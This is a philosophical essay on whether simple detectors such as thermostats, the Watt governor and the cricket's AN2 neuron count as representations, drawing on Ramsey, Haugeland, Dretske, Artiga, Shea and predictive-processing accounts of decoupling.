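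In neuroscience it can be hard to tell which structure a consumer uses. Morgan notes that a feature-detecting neuron fires at many different rates, but that on the traditional view only firing above some threshold matters to its job. Morgan also describes an artificial neural network that learned to work out the shapes of objects from their shading. Some of its units responded to images much as the "edge detectors" in the visual cortex do, but an analysis of their role in the network suggested that they were extracting the curvature of surfaces, not detecting edges. So knowing what a unit responds to doesn't tell us which structure the rest of the system uses.

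None of this helps to separate the strip from the wire at a fixed setting. The on/off furnace makes one distinction, and a wire with two states can carry it. A wire linking the proportional controller to the furnace would need six strengths of current, and it too would carry everything the furnace uses.

But turning the dial from 18 to 20 degrees moves the cut, so the furnace also burns at 18 and 19 degrees. Together, the nine possible cuts determine the whole order of the ten temperatures. The thermostat therefore relies on the order of all the bends over the range of the dial, even though it uses only one cut at a time. The wire's current depends only on whether the room is colder than the setting, so no device further along could use it to tell 12 degrees from 17. In at least this respect, the strip is more like a map than the wire is. The difference is modest, since it disappears if someone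 glues the dial in place.

### The scrambled thermostat

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that a thermostat does not need the order of its strip's shapes to match the order of the temperatures. They imagine altering the device so that the strip's shape at 33 degrees is closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34. The thermostat will work as well as before if the strip takes this shape only at 33 degrees and the shape puts the furnace in the right state for that temperature. They conclude that the similarity between the two orders plays no part in making a detector work.

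Gładziejewski and Miłkowski think a real map is different, and their example is the rat's hippocampus, which contains "place cells" that fire when the rat is in particular locations. The pattern of which cells tend to fire together matches the layout of those locations. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine putting a rat in a maze it has learned and distorting this pattern by a known amount. If the rat uses the match between the pattern and the maze, it should get worse at finding food in proportion to the distortion.

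This is a good test, but it isn't applied the same way in the two cases. In the maze, the experimenter distorts the vehicle and changes nothing else in the rat. In the thermostat, someone scrambles the strip and also makes sure that each new shape still has the right effect on the furnace. If we scramble only the strip, an ordinary thermostat fails. For example, if we swap the bends for 12 and 19 degrees, the furnace will burn in a warm room and stay off in a cold one. Conversely, a scrambled map can still work if its reader gets help. We could cut a street map into squares, shuffle them, and give the reader a list of where each square belongs. So even if a thermostat *could* work without ordered bends, that doesn't show that an ordinary one doesn't use their order.

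If we apply the distortion test consistently, it shows which distinctions a consumer uses. There are 45 ways to swap the bends for two of the ten temperatures. With the on/off furnace set to 18 degrees, 21 of the swaps make it respond wrongly and the other 24 make no difference. With the proportional controller, 39 swaps cause wrong responses and 6 make no difference. In each case, the number of swaps that cause wrong responses equals the number of pairs the consumer distinguishes. But a controller that had a separate connection for each bend, and took no account of their order, would give the same results, so the test doesn't show whether a consumer uses the order of the bends.

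Following the argument from the springs, one could instead reply that the order is still there in the scrambled thermostat, but we need a key to see it. If the scrambled shapes control the furnace correctly, they must stand in some relation that matches the order of the temperatures, and we can work out which relation from the wiring.

This reply is modelled on an idea from the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn. If only the four middle cells in a four-by-four sheet of brain cells are on, they form a square. When the columns are laid end to end in a single row, the sixth, seventh, tenth and eleventh cells are on, and nobody looking at the row would see a square. But the row can do everything the sheet did if the processes operating on it treat cells four places apart as side by side, and successive cells within each group of four as one above the other. Similarly, the sheet might have depicted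 a diamond if the processes had treated "above" as "diagonally above".

I find this convincing for the row of cells but not for the thermostat. The processes that operate on the row all apply one rule, that four places along means one step across. The scrambled thermostat might have no rule, only a list of separate connections that each switch the furnace on or off for a particular shape. If every list that works counts as a key, every device that works automatically has the right structure, and we are back to Newman's problem.

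Shea's example of vervet monkeys shows the difference between a rule and a list in nature. Vervets have distinct alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher up than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we could order the calls by their predators' heights. The monkeys rely only on the correlation between each call and its predator, not on that order, so Shea denies that the set of calls is a structural representation.

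Someone persuaded by the springs can agree about the set and still hold that each call is a structural representation by itself, because calling and silence correspond to the presence and absence of a predator. That view is consistent, but it makes "structural" mean only that two states of the vehicle go with two states of the world, which is already part of what "detector" means.

### Responding to a state never met before

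We can test whether a consumer uses the order of a vehicle's states, or only a list of what to do in each, by seeing how it responds to a new state. Suppose two proportional controllers give the right power at 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19 degrees. In one, a mechanical linkage opens the fuel valve further as the strip bends further. The other has a separate connection for each of the five bends. When the room first reaches 16 degrees, the linkage correctly puts the valve between its positions for 15 and 17 degrees. The other controller has no connection for 16 degrees, so it does nothing or something arbitrary.

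We could improve the controller by adding a rule that it responds to any new bend as it would to the most similar known one. That would often give roughly the right power, but only because the controller would now be using the similarity between bends. With a scrambled strip, the same rule could easily go wrong, because the bend for 16 degrees might look most like the bend for 19.

A single success might be luck. A controller that picked at random from six power levels would have a 1 in 6 chance of being right about one new temperature and a 1 in 216 chance of being right about three. An on/off device that picked at random would have a 1 in 8 chance of being right about three. So this test, too, is least informative about the simplest devices, although trying more temperatures can partly make up for that.

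The ordinary on/off thermostat passes the test. Even if the factory checked it only at 18 degrees, the furnace will burn when the room falls to 5 degrees, because the strip has moved past the point of contact and keeps the circuit closed. One contact works for every colder temperature, whereas a scrambled strip would need the right connection for each.

For the test to be fair, the state should be new to whatever process set up the consumer, including natural selection, and not just to the individual animal. A young cricket that responds correctly to its first bat may have inherited the right connection.

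Maps allow many more tests of this kind. A list of routes between ten places needs 45 entries, one for each pair, even if every route works in both directions. A map with ten dots covers all 45, including routes that nobody has ever taken. The psychologist Edward Tolman found that rats trained on a roundabout route to a goal immediately took a more direct path when he blocked the familiar one. A list of learned turns would not have contained the new path, so his result is some evidence that the rats relied on the layout. The evidence isn't decisive, because an animal that could see or smell where the goal was might head straight for it without a map. That is why the experiments Gładziejewski and Miłkowski discuss use mazes without reliable external landmarks.

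In his essay "True Believers" (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines enriching a thermostat in a way that has little to do with giving it finer states. He first points out that little ties an ordinary thermostat to temperature. With different attachments, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Replacing it with a proportional controller wouldn't tie it more closely to temperature, because engineers use them for tanks and trains too.

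Dennett instead adds connections. He gives the thermostat an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, an ear through which people can tell it that they are cold, and enough geography to conclude from being in Winnipeg in December that it is probably somewhere cold. Each addition reduces the number of other situations the device would fit, just as restoring landmarks to a coarse map of Madison stops it from fitting Waterbury. For example, a device that picks out shivering occupants doesn't fit a water tank, which has none. Dennett doesn't think real representation begins at any particular point in this process. But if the enriched thermostat learned that it was on its way to Winnipeg, it could turn up the heat before the strip had bent at all, which no refinement of the strip would allow.

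## Measuring how far a state is independent of its present cause

Dennett's enriched thermostat gains some independence of the present temperature, which finer granularity couldn't give it.

The philosopher John Haugeland made this kind of independence part of what representing is. In his essay "Representational Genera" (1991), a system is representational only if it meets three conditions:

1. It must coordinate its behaviour with features of the environment that aren't always reliably present to it.
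2. When such a feature is missing, something else stands in for it and guides behaviour in its place.
3. The stand-in belongs to a general scheme, in which a variety of related states can systematically stand in for other things.

Haugeland's contrasting case is a plant whose leaves track the sun. In a passage that The Brains Blog's *representing plants* (2017) reproduces, he argues that the plant needn't represent the sun, because the sun can guide the leaves directly. The sun is 150 million kilometres away, so "present" here has to mean that a usable signal is arriving now, not that the object is nearby.

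The strip, like the leaves, doesn't meet these conditions. The room always has a temperature and the strip is always in the room, so nothing has to stand in for a missing temperature. The wire to the furnace doesn't meet them either, so decoupling doesn't distinguish the strip from the wire. The walker's sketch meets all three conditions. Nobody can see the station from the kitchen table, the station's dot stands in for it, and the other dots stand in for other places by the same rule.

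### The Watt governor

The best-known dispute about directly driven devices concerns the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep the flywheel turning at a constant speed. Bechtel describes the mechanism in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle at a speed proportional to its own. Two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle and swing higher the faster it spins. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve. If the engine runs too fast, the arms rise and partly close the valve, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows. If the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and open the valve.

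The philosopher Tim van Gelder took the governor as a model of how cognition might work without representations. He gave four arguments that the angle of its arms does not represent the speed of the engine.

One argument against treating the governor as representational is that standard explanations of it never mention representations, which suggests that the notion doesn't help explain it. Bechtel replies that the word doesn't matter. In his view, we understand why the governor works only once we see that the arm angle stands in for the flywheel's speed and that this is why the valve uses it.

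Van Gelder also argues that the angle merely correlates with the speed, and that correlation isn't enough for representation. He is right about correlation in general, as the rock and the rail showed. But the valve depends on this correlation, and the engine runs steadily only because the angle correlates with the speed.

He next argues that even the correlation holds only once the engine has settled. If a drive belt snaps and the load suddenly drops, the flywheel speeds up, but the heavy balls take a moment to climb. During that moment, their angle fits the old speed better than the new one. This is an odd argument against representation, because a state that can fail to match its target seems to be one that can be wrong. The argument is more useful as a warning about decoupling. The lagging arms are briefly somewhat independent of the present speed, but this doesn't help the engine. The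 valve responds late, and with a badly designed governor the engine can repeatedly surge and slow.

Finally, van Gelder points out that the speed affects the angle while the angle, through the valve, continuously affects the speed, and he considers this relationship too subtle for the notion of representation to capture. But a pilot holding an aircraft level is also part of a loop. The altimeter's reading depends on the altitude, and the altitude depends on how the pilot responds to the reading, yet the altimeter still represents the altitude. Bechtel adds that the governor's three components work on different physical principles: steam pressure and resistance at the flywheel, centrifugal force at the arms, and mechanical linkage at the valve. We can therefore ask what the arms do for the valve, even though the system forms a loop.

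The psychologist Tonneau traces the disagreement to different conceptions of representation, which seems right, although both sides start from the idea that a representation stands in for something. For Bechtel, the arms stand in for the speed because they carry information about it and the valve uses that information. For Haugeland, whose definition van Gelder follows, the represented feature must sometimes be absent. The flywheel always drives the spindle while the engine runs, so by Haugeland's first condition the governor doesn't represent. This is a better reason for van Gelder's conclusion than any of his four arguments.

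### Tasks that need a stand-in

Van Gelder's argument was already circulating when the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio answered it in 1994. Their main reply doesn't depend on finding a representation in the governor. They object that a governor is the wrong example from which to draw conclusions about minds, because regulating an engine is not a "representation-hungry" task. A task is representation-hungry if it meets either of two conditions:

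- It requires reasoning about things that are absent, non-existent or counterfactual.
- It requires selective responses to features whose physical signs are complex and unruly.

Planning tomorrow's walk meets the first condition. Recognising Fodor's crumpled shirts meets the second, because they come in many shapes and colours, and no simple property of the light reaching the eye is common to all of them. The governor's task meets neither, because the engine's speed is always available as a single physical magnitude, the rotation of the spindle.

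This is a strong reply to anyone who generalises from engines to people. It explains why success at other tasks is poor evidence that minds can do without representations, though it doesn't prove that representation-hungry tasks require them.

Clark and Toribio end by proposing a continuum. At one end, the environment drives the system directly and there is hardly any representing. At the other, processing runs without external stimulation and depends entirely on internal states. A system's place on the continuum depends on how much computation is needed to turn its input into a form it can use. Clark and Toribio thus treat representational status as a matter of degree, with systems further along being more representational.

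The amount of computation and the degree of independence can vary separately. Recognising a crumpled shirt on the floor probably takes a lot of computation, but it may depend entirely on the light coming from the shirt. A simple timer that starts the furnace at six every morning computes almost nothing and needs no input from the room. So their two conditions describe different kinds of difficulty, and only the first concerns decoupling.

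Decoupling is different from detachment. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors calls a representation *detached* if it stands for something that is neither present in the current situation nor triggered by a recent one. A decoupled state can be about something in plain view, as long as that thing currently influences it less than usual. Because influence varies in strength, decoupling comes in degrees, whereas detachment seems to be all-or-nothing.

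### Weighing a reading against a prediction

Suppose that a thermostat acts on an estimate of the temperature, which it calculates from its sensor's present reading and a stored prediction:

estimate = *w* × reading + (1 − *w*) × prediction.

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. If the reading rises by one degree while the prediction stays the same, the estimate rises by *w* degrees. So in this simple case, 1 − *w* is a natural measure of how independent the estimate is of its present cause.

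On a January morning the sensor reads 20 degrees and the stored prediction is 10. Whether the thermostat should rely on the sensor reading depends on why the two differ. Sunlight may be falling on the sensor while the room is at 11 degrees, or someone may have lit a stove and warmed the room to 20.

| *w* | Estimate | Error if the room is at 11 | Error if the room is at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
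| 0.2 | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Neither extreme value of *w* is best in every case. With *w* = 1, the thermostat is an ordinary one, and sunlight causes it to register the wrong temperature. With *w* = 0, the sensor has no effect, so the thermostat doesn't respond to heat from the stove.

If we know how reliable the two sources usually are, we can work out the best weight. Suppose that both are right on average, that their errors are independent, and that the reading's errors have a standard deviation of 4 degrees and the prediction's a standard deviation of 2. The *precision* of each source is one divided by the square of its standard deviation, which gives 1/16 for the reading and 1/4 for the prediction. The weight that makes the average squared error smallest is the reading's share of the total precision:

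*w* = (1/16) / (1/16 + 1/4) = 0.2.

A more reliable sensor should get a larger weight. So there can be a good reason for a state to be mostly independent of its present input, and an equally good reason for the degree of independence to change.

The example also shows why decoupling is hard to measure by observation alone. If the reading and the prediction are both 20, the estimate is 20 whatever the weight. A system that predicts well will therefore look tightly coupled to its target even when the target has almost no influence on the estimate. To find *w*, we have to change the reading without changing the prediction and see how far the estimate moves.

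### Low, middle and high cases in the brain

According to predictive processing, an influential theory in neuroscience, something like this weighting goes on throughout the brain. Higher levels send predictions down to lower levels, and lower levels send back the *prediction error*, the difference between prediction and input. We can rewrite the thermostat's formula in the same terms:

estimate = prediction + *w* × (reading − prediction).

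With *w* = 0.2, the estimate is 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12, as before. The weight depends on the error's expected precision, so an error that is probably noise changes the estimate very little.

A graded account of decoupling builds on this theory. Brain areas differ in how much outside stimulation usually drives them, and precision weighting changes how independent some areas are of it from moment to moment. The account claims that features such as decoupling come in degrees but, unlike Clark and Toribio's continuum, not that representational status does.

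The retina shows a low degree of decoupling, though its activity doesn't simply copy the incoming light. Through lateral inhibition, it subtracts a prediction, which is a weighted sum of the surrounding signals, from the signal at each point. If the signal is 50 and the prediction is 48, the retina needs to pass on only the difference of 2. This removes redundant information, but it is weak evidence of even slight decoupling, because the same scene lights the neighbouring points at the same moment. If the lights go out, the prediction disappears along with the signal. Internal noise also affects the retina, but it is no more useful than the governor's lag.

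The middle case is the primary visual cortex, or V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex. Chong and colleagues (2016) used stimuli that made an object seem to rotate as it moved across the visual field. The stimuli contained no information about the rotation, but the researchers could read it from activity in V1. This is fairly direct evidence that present input doesn't fully determine activity in V1, but less direct evidence of decoupled *use*. The display that prompted the brain to fill in the rotation was still there, and the rest of the brain may not rely on what an experimenter can read from V1.

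The high case is the default mode network, a group of brain areas that is active when people aren't attending to the world around them, such as when they are daydreaming, remembering or planning. The evidence shows that the network as a whole can be active with little sensory input, but not what its individual states represent or which of them guide behaviour. The ordering of the three cases is only schematic, since it isn't based on a common measurement.

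A rat's place cells usually fire when the rat is in particular locations, but they can also fire when it is elsewhere, especially during rest or sleep and at points where it has to choose a route. This case is more telling because we know the vehicle and its usual cause, and we know that the cause is absent. It is still uncertain how much the firing contributes to the rat's choice.

Some of the evidence for precision weighting as the control comes from the pulvinar, the largest nucleus of the thalamus. Saalmann and colleagues (2012) found that during attention to the part of the visual field that certain pulvinar neurons respond to, those neurons fired more closely in time with rhythms in two visual areas of the cortex. Purushothaman and colleagues (2012) found that V1 responded less to visual input when the lateral pulvinar was inactive, and more when its neurons were excited. The second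 finding is stronger evidence because it shows the effect on V1 of changing pulvinar activity.

Both findings fit the idea that the pulvinar sets something like *w*, but they could also result from the pulvinar amplifying the input and the prediction equally. V1 would then respond more strongly without becoming any less independent of the input. To establish decoupling, an experiment would need to show that the prediction's share of the influence grows as the input's share shrinks. Work on the frontal cortex comes closer to the theory. Haarsma and colleagues (2020) found precision-weighted error signals there, linked them to dopamine, and reported that the weighting benefits learning, though learning faster from reliable errors is different from acting well without input.

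Echopraxia, the involuntary copying of other people's movements, is meant to show what happens when the control fails. When we watch someone wave, our own motor system prepares to some extent for waving. According to predictive processing, we stay still because the brain assigns a low precision to errors about the position of our own limbs. If the precision were too high, we would wave too. But the motor state in this example depends on a movement happening in front of us. The low precision separates the state from *action*, whereas the decoupling that matters for the strip is separation from the *target*. Imagining a wave with our eyes shut would involve both kinds of separation.

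### Too little separation and too much

Suppose that the thermostat's sensor jams at 10 degrees. Its reading no longer depends on the room, so it is perfectly independent by the measure 1 − *w*. It behaves exactly like the thermostat with *w* = 0 and a fixed prediction of 10. Independence therefore cannot be all that matters, because jamming a sensor makes its reading more independent without making it a better representation of the temperature.

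The measure should be whether behaviour still succeeds when the target isn't driving the state, and whether it succeeds for the right reason. The jammed sensor will be right by chance during a week when the unheated room stays near 10 degrees. A prediction based on many January mornings will be right because of how someone arrived at it, and a better one would change with the season. The cavefish's 47-hour clock is completely independent of daylight, but the fish can't use it to tell day from night.

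The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith looks for representation in a "middle distance" between rigid connection and complete disconnection. Drossbucket's *The middle distance*, a blog post about Smith's book *On the Origin of Objects*, explains the idea through Smith's examples, including an imaginary "super-sunflower" that grows among redwoods. In the popular account, an ordinary sunflower follows the sun but stops when a tree blocks the light. The super-sunflower keeps turning at about a quarter of a degree per minute, so it is facing roughly the right way when the sun reappears.

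If a redwood hides the sun for 40 minutes, the sun moves about 10 degrees. The ordinary flower stops turning and ends up 10 degrees behind. A super-sunflower that turns slightly too slowly, at 0.2 degrees per minute, ends up only 2 degrees behind. One that turns at 0.6 degrees per minute ends up 14 degrees ahead, which is a larger error than the ordinary flower's. All the flowers that keep turning are equally free of the sun's influence while it is hidden, but only some of them end up closer to its position than the ordinary flower does.

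Unlike Haugeland's sun-tracking plant, the super-sunflower meets his first two conditions, because the sun is sometimes missing and an internal process then guides the flower in its place. Smith more cautiously treats this kind of tracking as only a forerunner of meaning. As Drossbucket explains, Smith thinks genuine content needs a much richer pattern of contact and separation.

In another of his examples, a device is designed to rely on independence. A computer stores a 32-bit word together with a 6-bit code recording how many of its bits are ones, say 19. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in the word, the word will contain 18 or 20 ones while the code still records 19, and the mismatch reveals the error. The code would be useless if it changed whenever the word did, since the two would always match, or if it drifted at random.

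Smith also describes two imaginary worlds in which such devices couldn't exist. In one, everything consists of interlocking gears that turn together without slipping, so nothing can change independently. In the other, particles drift through empty space and never interact, so nothing can stay coordinated with anything else. The thermostat's strip resembles the gears, and the jammed sensor resembles the particles. A car's satellite navigation falls between them if it can estimate the car's position in a tunnel from its last known speed and direction. When the car comes out, the satellite signal corrects any accumulated error.

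### Being wrong and being offline

Philosophers often require that a representation be able to guide behaviour when the thing it represents is absent. Artiga objects that this conflates two demands. The first is that the state can occur, and cause behaviour, when what it represents is absent. Any state that can be false meets this demand. The second is that the system can use the state offline, as the walker does at the kitchen table. Artiga accepts the first as part of what representation is, but sees no good reason to require the second. He says the same of the demand that a system be able to detect its own errors, since this seems to require representations of its representations.

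A false alarm differs from offline use. Suppose something other than a bat produces ultrasound near a cricket. The cricket's AN2 neuron fires and the cricket steers away. If the neuron's firing represents a bat, it is false, and it has guided behaviour in the bat's absence. But the cricket isn't using the neuron offline, because a sound is driving it at that moment, just as a sound would if there were a bat.

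Artiga's ants are a similar case. Ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest in response to chemicals that are also present on living ants. Living ants normally produce other chemicals that act as signs of life and prevent the response. If an ant fails to produce them, its nestmates remove it alive. There is no corpse, but the ants are responding to an individual right in front of them.

Read literally, our definition of decoupling counts every false alarm as decoupling, because the target isn't driving the vehicle. Requiring success solves this problem, as long as we apply the requirement to a range of cases. A walker planning a route at home may be wrong about a bridge that has since collapsed, but such plans usually work when their targets are out of sight. By contrast, when AN2 fires with no bat nearby, the steering never helps the cricket escape from one.

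Bechtel reports an argument from Ruth Millikan about an instrument designed to detect radiation leaks. If no leak ever occurred, every alarm would be false, but each would still represent a leak. So an instrument could be wrong every time it went off and still have no capacity for offline use.

One could try to defend Haugeland by saying that AN2 represents ultrasound, not bats. Its firing in the example would then be accurate, and there would be no false alarm to explain. But Artiga notes that a neuroscientist could also trigger the neuron with an electrode. The firing would then be false whether AN2 represented ultrasound or bats, and the electrode's current would be driving it the whole time.

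## Testing whether the attribution explains anything

Calling that firing false assumes it has content. A physiologist could describe the episode without that assumption: the electrode excites AN2, AN2 excites the motor system, and the cricket turns. If this account is complete, calling the firing false is a comment on the episode that doesn't help explain it.

The same seems to be true on an ordinary night. A bat's ultrasound moves the eardrum, which activates the auditory receptors and then AN2, which causes the steering. This explanation is complete without mentioning content.

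Artiga (2016) sets out several versions of this challenge in *Liberal Representationalism*. The philosopher Tyler Burge starts from a description that adds to the bare chain what an organism can discriminate and what biological function this serves. Once we know that much about certain simple senses, he argues, adding conditions under which their states would be accurate "gains no empirical traction". Michael Rescorla says much the same about marine bacteria that contain magnetosomes, small organelles that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and so lead the bacteria to water with little oxygen. Biochemistry explains how they get there. When the field leads them astray, we could call the magnetosome's orientation inaccurate, but Rescorla thinks this would add nothing to the explanation.

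Ramsey, by contrast, objects that theories of detectors, however they are worded, give detectors the job of a relay. He doesn't object to detectors having a complete causal description, since a map in the head would have one too. An answer to Burge may therefore not satisfy Ramsey. Even if content is compatible with a complete causal description, he can still ask what AN2 does that the wire to the furnace doesn't.

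### Why the neuron is connected to steering

Dretske gives content a place in the explanation by distinguishing two kinds of cause. When the room cools this evening, the cooling makes the strip bend and the furnace start, so it is a *triggering cause*. But the cooling doesn't explain why the strip is connected to the furnace and not to the doorbell. An engineer connected them because the strip's bend varies with the temperature, and that fact about the bend is a *structuring cause*. It explains why one event leads to another, but not why the first event happened when it did.

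Artiga applies the distinction to the cricket. The bat's arrival is the triggering cause of AN2's firing. The structuring cause is the past correlation between AN2's firing and bats, which led to AN2 being selected for steering. The physiologist's chain describes the connection but doesn't explain why crickets have it.

Dretske accepted that innate states can represent, but denied that their content explains behaviour in this way. One of his reasons was that natural selection explains how common a trait is, not why a particular organism has it. Artiga replies that most philosophers now reject this claim about selection. By changing which variants are common, selection also changes which new variants are likely to arise. In any case, Dretske's account only requires the recruiting process to maintain a connection, which selection can do.

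Dretske's other reason was a thought experiment about moths, which also flee from bats. Suppose the neural state that signalled a bat suddenly began to signal a willing mate. The moths would keep fleeing, so what the state signals seems irrelevant to what they do. Artiga points out that moths that had learned to flee would also keep fleeing until they had time to relearn. Similarly, someone who has learned that a whistle means the kettle is boiling will go to the kitchen the first time a neighbour's parrot whistles, but nobody would conclude that the whistle's meaning played no part in forming the habit. The difference is that the person soon stops going to the kitchen, whereas correcting an innate response may take many generations.

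Giving content this role raises a more serious problem. On Dretske's account, AN2's firing began to represent bats only when selection recruited it. Before then the firing only correlated with bats, so the correlation caused the recruitment, not content. Artiga can give a better answer by appealing to how the connection was maintained. Once the firing represented bats, crickets that kept the connection survived partly because the firing was usually true. But "the firing was usually true" and "the firing usually occurred when bats were near" describe the same events, and the second doesn't mention content.

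### The same behaviour with different success

Shea changes what content is mainly supposed to explain, from why a movement occurs to why behaviour succeeds. We can see the difference with an interventionist account of causation, on which one thing is causally relevant to another if changing the first changes the second when other relevant factors are held fixed.

Gluing the thermostat's strip in place holds its curvature fixed, so the furnace does the same thing whatever the temperature. It also breaks the link between the curvature and the temperature, so the room no longer stays near the set temperature. The furnace responds to the curvature, but successful regulation depends on how the curvature relates to the room's temperature.

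Gładziejewski and Miłkowski use this contrast between action and success to argue that structural similarity is causally relevant. A map may produce the same movements whatever the town is like, but the traveller arrives only if the two match. Yet the experiment has the same result for a detector:

| What we hold fixed | How we break the link | Behaviour | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strip's curvature | The room's temperature changes and the curvature doesn't | The furnace does the same | The room gets too hot or too cold |
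| The times at which AN2 fires | Bats come at other times | The cricket makes the same turns | The turns no longer help it escape |
| The village sketch | The railway moves the station to the other end of the road | The walker takes the same route | The walker misses the train |

So it would be unfair to dismiss the cricket's content because AN2 would cause steering even without it. The walker's sketch would also cause the same walk without its content. And if the sketch's match with the village explains the walker's success, AN2's correlation with bats explains the cricket's. This is a reason to treat detectors and sketches alike, but it doesn't show that content explains success in either case, because the match and the correlation may be the whole explanation.

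Ganson, in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, uses interventions to make a positive case for detectors. He argues against the requirement that a representation be independent of any specific stimulus. He considers predators that avoid brightly coloured prey by instinct. The colour usually means that the prey isn't worth eating, but some harmless animals mimic it. If we increase the proportion of mimics, the colour becomes less informative and fewer acts of avoidance succeed, even though the predator's eyes, nerves and muscles work as before. In Ganson's view, this is evidence that the visual states have the job of conveying information, in addition to their causal role.

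Increasing the proportion of mimics can also change how much poisonous prey there is. We can separate the two effects by changing only which frogs are bright. Suppose a bird meets 100 frogs, of which 50 are poisonous and 50 are bright. At first, 45 of the bright frogs and 5 of the dull ones are poisonous. A bird that eats only dull frogs makes the right choice 45 + 45 = 90 times. If we then shuffle the colours so that 25 of the bright frogs and 25 of the dull ones are poisonous, the bird still avoids 50 frogs and eats 50, but it is right only 25 + 25 = 50 times. A bird that was immune to the poison and ate everything would do equally well before and after, because its success doesn't depend on any match between its states and the frogs.

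Flower growers actually intervene in this way. Many plants use the length of the night to time their flowering, and growers can make them flower out of season by lighting the greenhouse artificially. The light receptors still respond to light and control flowering. As Ganson points out, the growers have changed only what the return of light indicates about the time of year.

Ramsey has two examples that seem to show that such a role isn't enough for representation. In one, someone plants a tree because it makes shade on the porch more likely. The owner chose the tree because it changes a probability, but the tree informs nobody. A suggestion in Artiga's 2016 paper helps here. Giving someone food differs from telling them where food is, because food nourishes by itself, whereas a signal helps only if it leads to something else. The tree is like the food, because it supplies the shade itself.

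Ramsey's other example is a gun's firing pin, whose movement correlates with someone pulling the trigger. Ganson replies that this correlation is irrelevant to whether the gun achieves its purpose, so the pin is only a link in a causal chain. That seems wrong. If the pin moved equally often but at random, for example whenever someone knocked the gun, the gun would fire in the same way each time, but it would be useless and dangerous, because a gun should fire only when someone pulls the trigger. The pin and the current in the thermostat's wire give the same result as the strip, AN2 and the sketch.

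One could exclude the pin because it responds to the very event the gun is supposed to coordinate with, not to a sign of something further. But Ganson can't easily say this. He accepts that when a pupil shrinks in bright light, the light at the eye is itself what matters, yet he still treats the receptors' signals as conveying information. He includes them because they fit the same pattern as other signals, with a sender, a receiver and a state that coordinates the two. That is a reason to group biological signals together, but we can't tell from the intervention itself why a relay should be left out.

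### A trap with no female in it

Failed behaviour may reveal more than successful behaviour about whether attributing a representation explains anything. Pheromone traps give off the scent of a female moth that is ready to mate, and male clothes moths fly towards the scent and die in the trap. Artiga explains this by saying that something inside the moth represents a willing female. No female is present to cause the flight, so he concludes that a purely causal account has no alternative explanation. He adds that merely saying moths are built so that pheromones attract them isn't an explanation.

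This is too strong. The pheromone is present, and it causes the flight. The scent coming from the left explains why the moth turned left when it entered the room, but it doesn't explain why moths respond to the scent in a way that can kill them. To explain that, we have to mention females, but not absent ones. The moth's male ancestors that flew towards the scent usually found a real female and left more offspring.

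We also can't replace content with whatever the scent currently correlates with. If a museum's storeroom contains 10 females giving off the scent and 30 traps, a given source has a 0.25 probability of being a female and a 0.75 probability of being a trap. If present correlation determined content, the moth's state would represent traps, and a moth that flew into one would be responding to an accurate signal. Artiga notices this problem and accepts that an evolutionary function would single out females. The function of the moth's response is to bring it to a mate, so the trap fools it even where traps outnumber females.

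The moth example therefore meets the bare causal version of the challenge but not Burge's. Burge already allows functions, and the response's failure can be explained by its function, which is to lead the moth to females, when there wasn't one there. Nothing in the moth has to be broken for this to happen, just as a tin opener in working order can fail to open a tin that is too hard to cut.

### If content consists in functions and correlations

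The strongest objection to Artiga is that functions, correlations and causes explain everything, so content has nothing left to do. His 2016 paper analyses this as an exclusion argument:

1. A state is a representation only if assuming so has some explanatory value.
2. We can completely explain detectors by their non-representational properties, such as their functions and correlations.
3. If we can completely explain a state in that way, assuming that it is a representation has no explanatory value.

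It follows that detectors aren't representations. Artiga accepts the second premise but rejects the third because that premise assumes that the two explanations are independent. Air in a car tyre pushes harder as it warms. The faster motion of the molecules fully explains this, but temperature is still relevant, because for the air to be hotter just is for its molecules to move faster on average. According to *teleosemantics*, representation is similar. A state represents something because of the biological functions of the mechanisms that produce and use it. If that is right, a functional explanation of the cricket's escape already refers to the content of the cricket's state, in functional terms.

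The reply defeats the exclusion argument if teleosemantics or some similar theory is true. Artiga himself says that the argument's success depends on whether teleosemantics is true, which was already in dispute. But his reply depends on this too, since anyone who doubts that functions amount to content has no reason to accept that explaining something by functions explains it by content.

Schulte's *Challenging Liberal Representationalism* (2019) answers that the exclusion argument isn't the real explanatory challenge, and that Artiga's defence doesn't meet the real one. But Schulte's earlier *Perceptual representations* (2015) defends a teleosemantic account of perceptual states against Burge's charge that all such theories apply too widely. So one can explain content by functions and still deny that every state with the right sort of function has content.

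The appeal to identity protects an attribution from exclusion by the functional explanation, but it doesn't give us a reason to make the attribution. Suppose we say that crickets have guardian angels, and that having a guardian angel consists in having a neuron whose function is to steer you away from bats. Guardian angels would then explain why crickets survive, and this explanation wouldn't compete with the functional one, because the two are identical. Yet we would have learned nothing about crickets by mentioning angels.

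Temperature is a better example of an identification because the word was already useful in explanations. It appears in laws about pressure, melting and heat flow, and it lets us compare the air in a tyre with the mercury in a thermometer. If "represents" also connects cases that we would otherwise treat separately, identifying content with functions is informative. If it doesn't, then "AN2 represents bats" predicts exactly what the functional description predicts, and if Artiga's reply is right, the attribution can't count as an additional discovery about the cricket. His reply also doesn't help with Ramsey's challenge, since the wire to the furnace has a function too.

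As a fallback, Artiga suggests that the first premise may be too demanding, because a property can be real without being the most useful one to mention in every case. It may be enough that representation explains things in the central cases. This is a reasonable defence of the view that detectors are representations, but it doesn't support his later, stronger view that detectors are in no way marginal and their content explains as clearly as any other. The defence would work even if all the explanatory value came from beliefs and maps and none from detectors.

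### Bursts, spikes and dead ants

Artiga also argues that attributing content guides research. AN2 produces both isolated spikes and bursts of several spikes in rapid succession. If its activity represents bats, we should ask which pattern is the vehicle. The biologists Marsat and Pollack found that bursts, unlike isolated spikes, accurately detect marked increases in loudness. Bursts also reliably signal where the sound is coming from and predict what the cricket does. So the vehicle appears to be the burst, not spiking in general. This led to further questions, such as whether bursts help to filter out noise and whether AN2 adjusts its sensitivity to its surroundings.

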